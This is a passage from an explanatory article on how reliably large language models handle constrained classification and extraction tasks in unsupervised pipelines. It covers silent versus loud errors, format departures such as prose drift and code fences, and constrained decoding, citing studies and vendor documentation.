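# Can large language models be relied on for narrow, constrained tasks in pipelines that nobody supervises?

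## Constrained tasks, pipelines and what reliability means

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Most people use one as a chatbot, but companies also build these models into other software. One program sends the model a document and an instruction, and another reads the reply and acts on it, for example by moving money, putting a complaint in a queue or adding a row to a database. The model's job is often a constrained task, meaning that the designer has fixed the permitted outputs in advance. If the software acts on each reply without a person reading it first, the whole chain is an unsupervised pipeline. The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which is a way of training models.

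An online shop might use a language model for classification, giving each customer message one of five labels: billing, delivery, returns, technical fault or other. For the message "You charged me twice for the kettle", the model should answer "billing" and nothing else. The shop might also use the model for structured extraction, which means copying or deriving facts from a document into named fields. From a PDF invoice, it needs twelve fields: supplier name, supplier tax number, invoice number, invoice date, due date, purchase order number, currency, net amount, tax rate, tax amount, total and bank account. Both tasks are easy for a person with a minute to spare, but problems start when a machine does them thousands of times a day and nobody checks the results.

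Such pipelines can be very large. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes one that labels hundreds of millions of sampled Bing Chat conversations each week by topic, user expertise and satisfaction. No staff could read all those labels. Instead, code strips stray characters from the model's replies, treats "create" and "created" as the same label, and relabels invalid answers.

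### How a reply becomes an action

A model writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the only possible tokens are "billing" and "returns", and "billing" scores one point higher. The model picks "billing" 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the top-scoring token.

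Setting the temperature to zero doesn't quite guarantee the same answer every time. In the Princeton University paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could and still expected some variation. Rounding in computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations, which can change with the other requests a server is handling. They also couldn't set the temperature for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

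Nothing in this procedure checks whether "billing" is correct. A program parses the model's text, turning it into data it can address by name. A validator, code that tests the parsed data against rules, then accepts or rejects the result, and the program acts on whatever is accepted. Many of the rules come from a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits that an output must satisfy. The validator rejects an invoice date of "soon" but accepts 3 April, even if the date on the paper invoice is 4 March.

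The rejected "soon" is a loud failure, one that the software can detect by itself. The wrong date is a silent error, a wrong value or label in an output that passes every automatic check. Whether an error is loud or silent depends on the checks. If the shop adds a rule that net amount plus tax must equal the total, the software will detect some wrong totals that it used to accept. Conversely, when Microsoft's code relabels an invalid classification, it replaces a detectable failure with a permitted label, which may be wrong.

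### Four things people mean by "reliable"

Someone who calls an extraction system reliable may only mean that it is usually right, for example that 99.5% of the fields in some sample were correct. This average doesn't show which fields were wrong, or whether the sample resembled the mail the system will process next month.

A stricter buyer wants the system to be right on every item in a stated range, such as every typed, one-page invoice in euros from a supplier already on file. This is close to how classical reliability engineering defines reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues give as roughly the chance that a system will do its job without failing, over a set length of time and under conditions specified in advance. They argue that this definition can't yet be applied to AI agents, which are models that take actions over many steps, because nobody can say exactly what counts as a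 failure, what demands an agent will face or where its operating conditions end. The first two seem easier to specify for a constrained task, since a wrong invoice total is clearly a failure and last month's invoices are a decent guide to the demands. The operating conditions are still hard to specify, because a supplier can redesign its invoice without notice.

Repeatability is a separate property, meaning that the same input gives the same output on every run. In one of Microsoft's experiments, engineers put ten conversations into a single prompt, and on average 15–20% of the subject labels changed between repeated runs. If each conversation has one correct label, at least one run is wrong wherever two runs disagree, so the average run gets at least 7.5–10% of the labels wrong. But repeatable output can still be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by running a task several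 times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and three in five give 0.04. No successes in five also give 1, because the result is the same every time.

Finally, "reliable" can mean that when the system fails, the software detects it. Machines partly had this property long before language models. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, tested an automatic scanner on patient questionnaires. When the scanner could not read an answer, it stopped until a person supplied the correct code. It needed a person for 20% of the handwritten numbers, but for no more than about 2% of the items on any tick-box questionnaire. Those stops were loud failures, but 3 of 297 handwritten digit fields still came out wrong.

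The Princeton scheme cuts the subject up somewhat differently. It has twelve metrics under four dimensions:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is about whether performance survives technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability concerns the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual success.
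- Safety measures how often the system breaks set rules, and how much harm follows. For an invoice, this is the difference between a misspelt supplier name and a wrong bank account.

Rabanser and colleagues treat accuracy as capability and measure it separately from reliability. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of 165 general-assistant tasks and one of 26 customer-service tasks, and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The tasks involved multiple steps and tools, so the scores do not transfer to a five-label classifier. Reliability improved more on the customer-service tasks, which is mildly encouraging for constrained work. The researchers suggest that the more structured nature of these tasks may make consistent behavior easier, though they allow for other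 explanations.

### When nobody reads the output

Which of these properties matters most depends on whether a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues contrast coding assistants, where a person approves each suggestion, with unattended workflows, where the output is the final action. They write that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous ...".

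Suppose two hypothetical systems each have 10,000 invoices to process. System A stops on 300, which go into a queue for a clerk, and gets 20 wrong without any sign of trouble. System B never stops and gets 100 wrong. B gets more invoices right, 9,900 against A's 9,680, and might well be the better choice if someone carefully checked the output. If nobody checks it, the errors that matter are the ones nobody gets a chance to fix, and A puts a fifth as many of those into the accounts, though it takes up the clerk's time.

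Mustafa (2026), in *O-Funnel*, turns this into a design rule: an extractor should be "complete or loud", meaning that it never silently drops content and always reports which fields it could not fill and why. Mustafa's criticism is directed at regular expressions, the handwritten text patterns that much extraction software still uses, and not at language models. On 34,989 records from the medical database PubMed, a parser that used them had a perfect score of 1.00 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and wrong values. After Mustafa renamed five elements in the files, the score fell to 0.20. A pattern that no longer fits can return nothing, or the wrong piece of text, without reporting an error. Replacing a language model with conventional code therefore does not, by itself, get rid of silent errors.

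### A day's invoices

Suppose 10,000 invoices arrive each day and the model gets each of the twelve fields right 99.5% of the time. If errors fall on fields independently, the chance that a whole invoice is right is 0.995¹², or about 94.2%. The remaining 5.8% comes to about 580 faulty records a day. To get 999 perfect invoices in every 1,000, accuracy per field would have to reach the twelfth root of 0.999, about 99.992%, which is one wrong field in 12,000 instead of one in 200.

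The figure of 580 faulty invoices assumes that errors are independent, which is probably false. The 600 wrong fields among the day's 120,000 could be spread over as many as 600 invoices, with one error on each, or as few as 50, with twelve on each. Anything that makes errors cluster on the same invoice, such as a smudged scan or an unfamiliar layout, brings the number of faulty invoices below 580.

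Errors in human data entry can cluster strongly. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports first-pass entry errors at four study sites. At one of them, 1.54% of values were wrong, and each of the 1,492 subjects had about 1,000 values. Yet 56% of the records had no errors, and the rest had 35 each on average. If the errors had been independent, almost every record would have had at least one. Error rates at the four sites ranged from about 0.02% to 2.12% of values.

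Clustering of errors within an invoice reduces the number of faulty records, but clustering across invoices makes the daily total vary more. If errors were fully independent, the total would stay between roughly 540 and 630 on most days. But if a large supplier changes its template and the model starts reading the due date as the invoice date, every invoice from that supplier will have the same error that morning. A daily average of 580 could then reflect many days with few faulty records and a few days with very many.

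### Capability is a different measurement

The leading models are now very capable, but they may still not handle invoices reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR expresses models' abilities as time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

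A pipeline may need 999 successes in 1,000, and the length of task a model can complete falls quickly as the required success rate rises. GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long overtaken, could handle tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures cited by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. METR fits a logistic curve against the logarithm of task length. Extending such a curve through those two points to 99.9% gives tasks of under two seconds.

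The two-second estimate is not reliable. METR does not report even a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar upward trend, so general progress presumably helps. But the published horizons contain almost no information about performance at a 99.9% success rate.

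Volume doesn't make a task longer in METR's sense either. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and by the same logic 10,000 invoices are a very short task done 10,000 times. The important question is then how failures are spread across the items. METR observed that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If invoices follow a similar pattern, the model will fail on some layouts every day and never on others.

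A system can be highly reliable without much capability if its task is narrow enough. The scanner studied by Paulsen and colleagues could not understand language, but it made 1 error in 21,608 tick-box fields. Two people typing the forms independently also made 1 error, and a single typist made 8.

### What people manage

The fair comparison for a model is whatever would otherwise do the job, which for most of the history of office work was a person at a keyboard. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The table applies those rates to the invoice example and includes the assumed model for comparison.

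| Method | Fields wrong | Faulty invoices per 10,000, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two people type a structured form, a third settles differences | 0.14% | 170 |
| One person types a structured form | 0.29% | 340 |
| The model assumed above | 0.50% | 580 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 850 |
| A person finds the facts in medical records | 6.57% | 5,580 |

Whether the assumed model makes fewer errors than a person depends on which human task reading invoices resembles. Typing from a form, where each value has its own box, is easier than finding facts in a patient's file. Invoices fall somewhere between, because their values are labelled but each supplier arranges them differently. The pooled error rates are also rough. Individual results ranged from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields, and different ways of counting can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Garza and colleagues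 also suspect that researchers with low error rates were more likely to publish them.

Extraction from research papers seems to be even less accurate. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, a trial protocol, cites a study in which people extracting data alone for systematic reviews had an error rate of about 30%, regardless of experience. Any small discrepancy from the reference answer counted as an error, which is a stricter standard than most businesses would apply.

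People also make silent errors, such as a mistyped total that looks like any other. Double entry is an old way to catch some of them, since two typists rarely slip at the same place and software can flag every disagreement. At the West African sites, a supervisor corrected the flagged values and the recorded error rate fell to 0%, meaning that no known disagreement remained. If both typists had misread a smudged 7 as a 1, the comparison would have missed it.

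Having a person check the pipeline's output would not remove every error either. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields. If a clerk checking the day's invoices missed faulty records at those rates, about 95 to 175 of the 580 faulty records would still go through.

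## How a model departs from the requested format

The 580 faulty invoices a day all came from replies the software could read. Some replies fail earlier, because the model returns something other than the bare label or object the program requires. Such a reply is a format error if the program cannot parse it or it breaks the schema. Many pipelines require JSON, a text notation that puts named values between braces. In JSON, the right reply to the message about the kettle is `{"label": "billing"}`, with nothing before or after it.

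### Why the instruction does not always hold

An instruction such as "Return only JSON" is part of the prompt, so it changes how likely each token is but doesn't rule any out. The model can still depart from the format unless the developer also uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it.

Chat training gives a model habits that can conflict with the format instruction. Developers start with a base model, which only continues text, and train it further on example requests and good replies. This step, called instruction tuning, produces an assistant that opens with a friendly sentence and puts code in a formatted block. People tend to like these additions, but a parser that expects only the requested format can't use them.

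These habits seem to be linked to the model's ability to do the task at all. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models ordinary questions plus a trivial rule, such as a ban on commas. The answers became 14–48% less comprehensive in side-by-side ratings. In the most fragile model, banning the opener "Certainly!" was enough to cut comprehensiveness by 40%. Base models under the same rules showed no systematic loss. The researchers could also predict the length of an instruction-tuned model's reply from its internal state before it had written a word, but they could not do this for base models. These tests used free text, so they are only indirect evidence about JSON, but they suggest that instruction tuning makes models fix much of a reply's shape very early.

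The chat format may add to the effect. Chat software puts markers around each turn to show who is speaking, and *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that such markers make a model's writing less varied. Replies to open-ended requests were similar even at high temperature.

The first token matters so much because a model can't delete what it has written. Suppose only two openings are possible, a brace and the word "Here", and the brace scores 3.5 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model opens with the brace 97% of the time. The other 3% of the time it opens with "Here", every later token depends on that word, and the most likely continuation is something like "is the classification you asked for". Opening with a code fence, the mark that starts a block of code in a chat window, constrains the rest of the reply in the same way.

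Setting the temperature to zero gets rid of that 3%, but a small change in the prompt can then make the model break the format every time. If rewording the prompt lowers the brace's score by four points, "Here" leads by half a point, and the model will always open with it.

### What arrives instead

The specimens below are invented. In most of them the model has understood the message or the invoice perfectly well.

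| Departure | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Prose before the object | `Here is the classification: {"label": "billing"}` |
| Prose after the object | `{"label": "billing"} The customer reports a double charge.` |
| Code fence | Three backticks and the word "json", then `{"label": "billing"}`, then three more backticks |
| Returned schema | `{"type": "object", "properties": {"label": {"type": "string"}}, "required": ["label"]}` |
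| Label outside the list | `{"label": "payment dispute"}` |
| Over-long field, where the limit is 12 characters | `{"invoice_number": "INV-2291 (replaces INV-2270)"}` |
| Truncation | `{"supplier_name": "Hartley Kitchens Ltd", "invoice_num` |
| Refusal | `I'm sorry, but I can't process bank details.` |
| Empty reply | Nothing at all |

Counting these failures with software requires more precise definitions. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) wrote a program that sorts failed replies by fixed rules. A reply has a prose preamble if it does not start with a bracket, brace or code fence and has at least 20 characters of prose before an object. It counts as a returned schema if the object's top-level names include at least two terms from the schema language, such as "properties" and "required".

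Models can also put prose inside the JSON object, as in `{"label": "Sure! This one is billing"}`. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) tested 26 models on 228 items with a JSON setting switched on, and still found introductions and reasoning in and around the field values. Phi-3.5, a small model, produced unusable output 83.3% of the time.

Markdown, the formatting notation used by chat programs, marks the start and end of a block of code with a line of three backticks, called a code fence. A chat program displays the block as a box, but a strict JSON parser stops at the first backtick. Because the opening and closing fences are the same, a fence inside the block can end it too early. In *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026), nine models wrote about 37,600 documents, and 38.0% of the complete replies in the main test had the right content but broken fences.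 Many of the prompts were designed to provoke this error, so 38.0% is not an everyday rate. JSON broke much less often, presumably because its opening and closing braces are different characters. A pipeline is most at risk when a field contains a fence, for example when a customer has pasted code into a complaint, because a parser that reads only as far as the next fence will cut the record short.

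The prompt usually contains the schema, and the model may copy it out instead of filling it in. Because the schema is written in JSON, the copy parses, so only the validator can catch it, and some validators won't. Verma left the validation library on its default setting, which ignores unexpected fields. Under that setting, a copied schema would pass if every field were optional, and the database would receive an empty record.

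When a model returns a label outside the list, the problem is sometimes the list. A customer who disputes a payment for returned goods fits two of the shop's five labels, and "payment dispute" is arguably a better description than either. Verma gives a similar case in which identifiers had to begin with a letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`. It could have put "building" in front, but it had no instruction to do so.

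Fields that exceed a length limit often do so only slightly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke a 250-character limit on a notes field in Verma's tests, it overshot by 9% on average. Tokens vary in length, which probably makes character limits hard to follow.

Truncation happens when a reply reaches the developer's token limit. The model's interface reports this in a separate field, usually called the finish reason, which Lee and Kang used to exclude cut-off replies from their results. A truncated JSON object lacks its closing brace, so parsing it produces an error. A plain list with one invoice item per line is riskier. If the limit falls between two lines, the program receives 31 good lines out of 40 and won't detect the loss unless it checks the finish reason.

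Refusals and empty replies also usually cause a visible error, at least when the program expects JSON. If the code files every unreadable reply under "other", though, the failure goes unnoticed.

### Prose drift at temperature zero

In prose drift, a model answers in conversational sentences where the prompt asked for a bare label. The best-known measurement of it is in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026). Liu and Meng took 150 queries of four task types and wrote five variants of each, some changing words, some changing the sentence structure, and some expanding on the meaning. They gave all 900 prompts, including the originals, to five compact models from 2025 at temperature zero. Where the task called for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies to the reworded prompts still contained the correct label. Liu and Meng report that the other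 78% or so fell outside the set of permitted answers.

Liu and Meng's 22% is the share of replies in which the correct label appeared as a whole word anywhere in the output. "I would say this is a billing matter" counts, although this kind of prose breaks a pipeline. The share of replies that consisted of a bare label could therefore be well below 22%.

The measure can also count a correct answer as a failure. A reply that says "the customer was overcharged" identifies the right problem but fails because it doesn't contain the word "billing". The two percentages also add up to 100, with no separate category for replies that use a permitted label but the wrong one, so the 78% may include some ordinary mistakes. And if a rewording also weakened the instruction to reply with only a label, the failures are partly due to the prompt.

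Five small models provide limited evidence about the large models of late 2026, but the results are still relevant because small models are cheap and developers use them for jobs like five-label classification. The type of task predicted the drift better than the choice of model did. If that holds more widely, swapping one small model for another may not help much, and developers would do better to test the exact prompt they will run in production.

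### Wording or chance?

A single run per prompt can't show whether the wording caused a failure or the model would have failed anyway. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) therefore wrote their instructions in four ways and ran each version three times, at a temperature of 0.2 and without repairing any output. They asked eight open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 short news items into four categories. Each reply had to be a JSON object with exactly three fields: the label, a supporting quotation of 5 to 10 words, and a list of three telling phrases from the text.

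The table shows how often a valid JSON object appeared anywhere in the reply, for four of the eight models.

| Model | Original wording | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |

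Under the original wording, Qwen produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the news items, so chance does not explain its collapse. It was still doing the task under the other wordings, where its labels matched the original ones about 94–95% of the time. In the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen labels a golf story "Sports" under both the original wording and the first rewording. Under the rewording, however, it leaves out the square brackets around the three phrases, which makes the whole object unreadable.

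Maiti and Chowdhury describe the four versions as the same instructions in different words, but the prompts in their appendix are not quite equivalent. The original and the second rewording both say that the three phrases must be "a list". The first and third rewordings never use the word, and Qwen did very badly on those two. Missing brackets are what one would expect if the prompt no longer made clear that the output should be a list. So part of what looks like fragility may be a reasonable response to a vaguer instruction. The missing word can't explain every failure, because Llama-3-8B failed on both the first and second rewordings, though the second includes the word, and did fine on the third, which doesn't. Either way, someone who tidies up a prompt can unknowingly remove a word that the format depended on.

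Even the good scores include many replies that did not follow the format instruction. All four versions of the prompt told the models to output only JSON, but no model did so in more than 15.4% of its replies under any wording, and Falcon3-7B never did. The replies usually contained a valid object with other text around it. The experiment also cut replies off at 150 tokens, which may have broken some long-winded answers.

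### Newer models

Large recent models keep to the requested format far more reliably. Rani and Rossow (2026) used three of them in *Beyond Reproducibility* to judge 250 warnings that security scanners had raised about published research code. Each model had to return a structured record with a label and its reasons. If the record broke the schema, the software prompted the model to repair it. When the models answered in a single pass, GPT-5.6 needed no repairs, GLM-5.2 needed them on 7 of the 250 warnings, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed one. Sonnet 5 also never gave a usable reply on two warnings, returning an empty or unreadable one three times in a row. In a second mode, the models could search the code for up to 12 steps before answering. No records needed repair in this mode, but Sonnet 5 once used all 12 steps without giving an answer.

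GLM-5.2's rate of 2.8% would mean 280 repairs a day in the invoice example, which retries could probably handle. GPT-5.6 had no format failures in 250 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be around 1%. In the same single-pass mode, when asked only whether a warning was relevant to security, it got 58 of the 250 wrong, all in correctly formatted JSON.

A larger test gives similar rates. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, includes a task in which each model returns a verdict in JSON. Out of 872 replies, the benchmark's parser could read all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, all but one from GLM-5.3, all but two from Kimi K3 and all but 14 from Claude Opus 5.

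These rates depend on the format requirements as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures on EHR-Bench but failed 3.5% of attempts in Verma's tests, mostly because identifiers broke a required pattern. EHR-Bench's figure measures only whether the JSON could be decoded, whereas Verma also enforced patterns and length limits and rejected any reply inside a code fence. A vendor's claim of "100% valid JSON" is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will satisfy a particular company's schema.

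Newer models don't always follow the requested format more reliably. Verma found that returned schemas were the main failure of GPT-4o and never appeared with the GPT-5.6 models. But code fences, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced, were the most common failure of Sonnet 5. A pipeline with no code to remove fences could run for months on the older model, then fail to parse replies from the newer one.

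### How the parser changes the result

A correct answer can score zero if the parser can't read it. In EHR-Bench, the parser could read only 298 of the 872 replies from MiniMax-M3 (34.17%), even though it looked for JSON inside a code fence, then tried the whole reply, then tried everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. When the researchers searched the text for a verdict without requiring valid JSON, they found exactly one in every reply, and 611 of the 872 were correct. Because unreadable replies scored zero for their verdicts, a model that was right 70% of the time could not have scored above about 34%. Someone choosing a model from those scores alone would conclude that it was bad at judging job applicants, when much of the problem was its formatting.

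In a running pipeline, this kind of mistake is at least easy to notice. A careless parser is worse because it makes wrong answers look valid. Suppose the shop's program looks for the first permitted label in the reply. If the model writes, "This is not a billing problem, since the customer wants to send the kettle back", the program files the message under billing. A refusal can cause the same error. If the model replies, "I can't help with billing questions", the program records "billing" as the answer, although the model never gave one.

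A reply can also contain more than one JSON object. Some models write an answer, reason about it and then correct it, so the reply has `{"label": "billing"}` near the top and `{"label": "returns"}` at the end. A parser that takes the first valid object will return the answer the model discarded, while one that reads from the first brace to the last will raise an error because of the text in between.

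Developers can reduce the risk by accepting a loosely formatted reply only if it contains exactly one permitted label. This check would reject a reply that names both billing and returns, but it would still accept the sentence about the kettle, because "billing" is the only label in it.

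## Constrained decoding and what its guarantee covers

Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break the required format, so the model can't write the stray sentence that a tolerant parser would have to handle afterwards. The large model companies sell this as "structured outputs", and free software does the same for models that a business runs itself. The technique removes most of the format errors described above, but when nobody reads the output, what the model writes in place of the broken replies matters just as much.

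### Masking, step by step

Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into a grammar (a set of rules for building permitted text) or an automaton (a map of positions in the text and the characters that may follow each one). For the shop's five labels, the map starts with `{"label": "`, branches into the five labels, and ends each branch with a quotation mark and a brace. Models write tokens rather than characters, so the software must also work out which tokens fit the map. At the branching point, "b", "bill" and "billing" may all be allowed, but after "bill", only tokens that start to spell "ing" are allowed.

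The writing itself is then a loop, as Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set it out in *JSONSchemaBench*:

1. The software updates its position in the grammar.
2. It computes a mask, which marks each token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden.
3. The model computes its usual scores for all tokens.
4. The software removes the forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1.
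5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again, until it picks the token that ends the reply.

In symbols, the new probability of token s at step t is

P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) · 1[s_t allowed] / Z_t

P(s_t) is the model's own probability for the token, and the term in square brackets is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one. Z_t is the total of the model's probabilities for the allowed tokens. Suppose that after the opening quotation mark the model assigns 60% to "billing", 20% to "returns" and 20% to "payment", the start of the unlisted label "payment dispute". The mask removes "payment", so Z_t is 0.8. "Billing" rises to 0.6/0.8, or 75%, and "returns" to 25%.

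The same step prevents prose drift. If the reply must open with a brace, it does, even after a rewording that would otherwise have made "Here" the most likely first word. The step also prevents code fences, copied schemas and invented labels.

Constrained decoding can slow generation down or speed it up, depending on the software. Geng and colleagues found that one engine, Outlines, took 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a typical schema and then at least doubled the time per token in most of their tests. Another, Guidance, cut the time per token by more than half on simple schemas, because it skips the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation.

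### What the vendors promise

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says the model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema", and gives the exceptions further down. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives a similar guarantee, also with exceptions. Neither guarantee covers refusals, whose text need not match the schema, or truncated replies.

Software can detect both cases if the developer writes code to check for them. OpenAI puts a refusal in a separate field. Anthropic reports it in the finish reason but still returns a success status code, so a program that checks only for server errors will treat the refusal as an ordinary reply.

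Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalization of labels. If the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" without an error or special stop reason. A program that requires an exact match may then silently file the complaint under "other".

Constrained decoding does not guarantee that the values in the output are correct. Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to validate values in their own code and to prepare for outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. OpenAI warns that a model may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to fill in the schema.

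The vendors also enforce different parts of the schema language. The table compares their documentation from the second half of 2026.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pattern that a text must match | Yes | Simple patterns | Not listed |
| Limits on the number of items in a list | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes |
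| Optional fields | No, but a field may allow null | Up to 24 per request | Yes |

A developer's schema can include rules that the vendor doesn't enforce during decoding, such as a requirement that an invoice total be at least 100. Anthropic's software library removes that rule from the schema, adds it to the field's description as a hint to the model, and in most cases checks the reply against it afterwards. So part of the developer's original schema constrains the reply and part validates it. If validation fails, the developer has to handle an error.

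The order of the fields can affect the answer. Because a model can't revise what it has written, an explanation helps it choose a label only if the explanation comes first. OpenAI follows the order in the schema. Google does too for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, so if a developer lists an optional explanation above a required label, the model still writes the label first and the explanation can't influence it. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

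### Grammars that are too loose or too tight

Constrained decoding can guarantee that output satisfies a schema only if the system translates the schema into a grammar correctly. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software projects, and counted how often each system accepted a schema and then produced output that satisfied it.

A small Llama model succeeded on 65% of schemas with 10 to 30 fields when unconstrained, and on 86% with Guidance, the best engine. For schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the figures were 13% and 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of these large schemas, but its output was valid for all the ones it accepted. The comparison between commercial systems and free engines is loose because the commercial systems used their own models. It is also out of date because vendors now support more schema features.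 Google, for example, has added numeric limits and fields that can take one of several forms. The difference in policy still matters, because a service that rejects a schema gives the developer an error message before any invoice arrives.

Geng and colleagues also ran four free engines on the schema language's official test suite, which has 45 categories of feature. Each test supplies some objects the engine should permit and some it should block. The table shows how many categories had each kind of failure at least once.

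| Failure | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not compile the schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Blocked valid output | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Permitted invalid output | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar compiled almost every schema, but in doing so it allowed some invalid output. A pipeline with a validator can tolerate this, because the validator can check the finished object against the full schema. Blocking valid output is worse, because if the grammar excludes the correct value, the model has to write a different one, and the validator will accept it.

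Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the right answer is 89000 and the model would naturally write "89,000", but the grammar for numbers forbids the comma. After writing "89", the model might write a zero in place of the comma, then the three zeros that would have followed it, producing 890000. On an invoice, that number would be valid under the grammar but would cause a tenfold overpayment.

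### The dispute over accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models solved problems less well when they had to reason inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker et al., 2026) put the losses found in this and later work at 10–30%. Will Kurt of dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the 2024 experiments used poor prompts and poorly designed schemas. When Geng and colleagues reran three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts, constrained decoding helped slightly. On grade-school math problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 80.1% right without constraints and 81.6–83.8% with them, depending on the engine.

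Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, then proved that masking can't lower the chance of the right answer as long as everything else stays the same. The proof is short. A model's probability of writing a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token. Masking divides each of those by Z_t, so for any answer Y that the grammar permits,

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

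Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. If Y is the correct answer, the model is therefore at least as likely to write it with the mask as without. The chance rises if the mask removes any token with a positive probability along the way to the correct answer.

At temperature zero, masking changes only the replies that would have broken the format, because the mask allows every token of a valid reply.

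The proof depends on several conditions, and most of the dispute is about them. The grammar must permit the correct answer. At every step, at least one allowed token must have a positive probability, which is nearly always true in practice. The prompt and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer must be the same with and without the mask. Finally, the grammar and the scoring must use the same rule for which replies count.

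That last condition is easy to break. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many developers accept JSON inside a code fence, but a typical grammar forbids the fence. Suppose a model writes the right answer inside a fence 60% of the time, the right answer without a fence 30%, and a wrong answer without a fence 10%. With a parser that strips fences, the model is right 90% of the time. If masking enforces a grammar that forbids the fence, Z is 0.4 at the first step and accuracy falls to 0.3/0.4, or 75%, because the grammar excludes correct answers that the parser would have accepted.

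The condition about the prompt can fail even if the developer doesn't edit the prompt, because Anthropic automatically adds an instruction explaining the expected format when someone turns on structured outputs. A before-and-after test on the live service therefore changes both the prompt and the decoding method.

### Eleven models

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten of them solved problems, and the eleventh only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The main tasks were grade-school math and a puzzle in which the model joins up the last letters of four names, or of eight names in a harder version. They compared three ways of producing the same JSON answer:

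- The model writes one JSON object with a field for its reasoning and a field for its answer.
- The model reasons in ordinary prose, then switches to constrained JSON for the answer alone.
- The model reasons in prose, and a second call turns the result into JSON.

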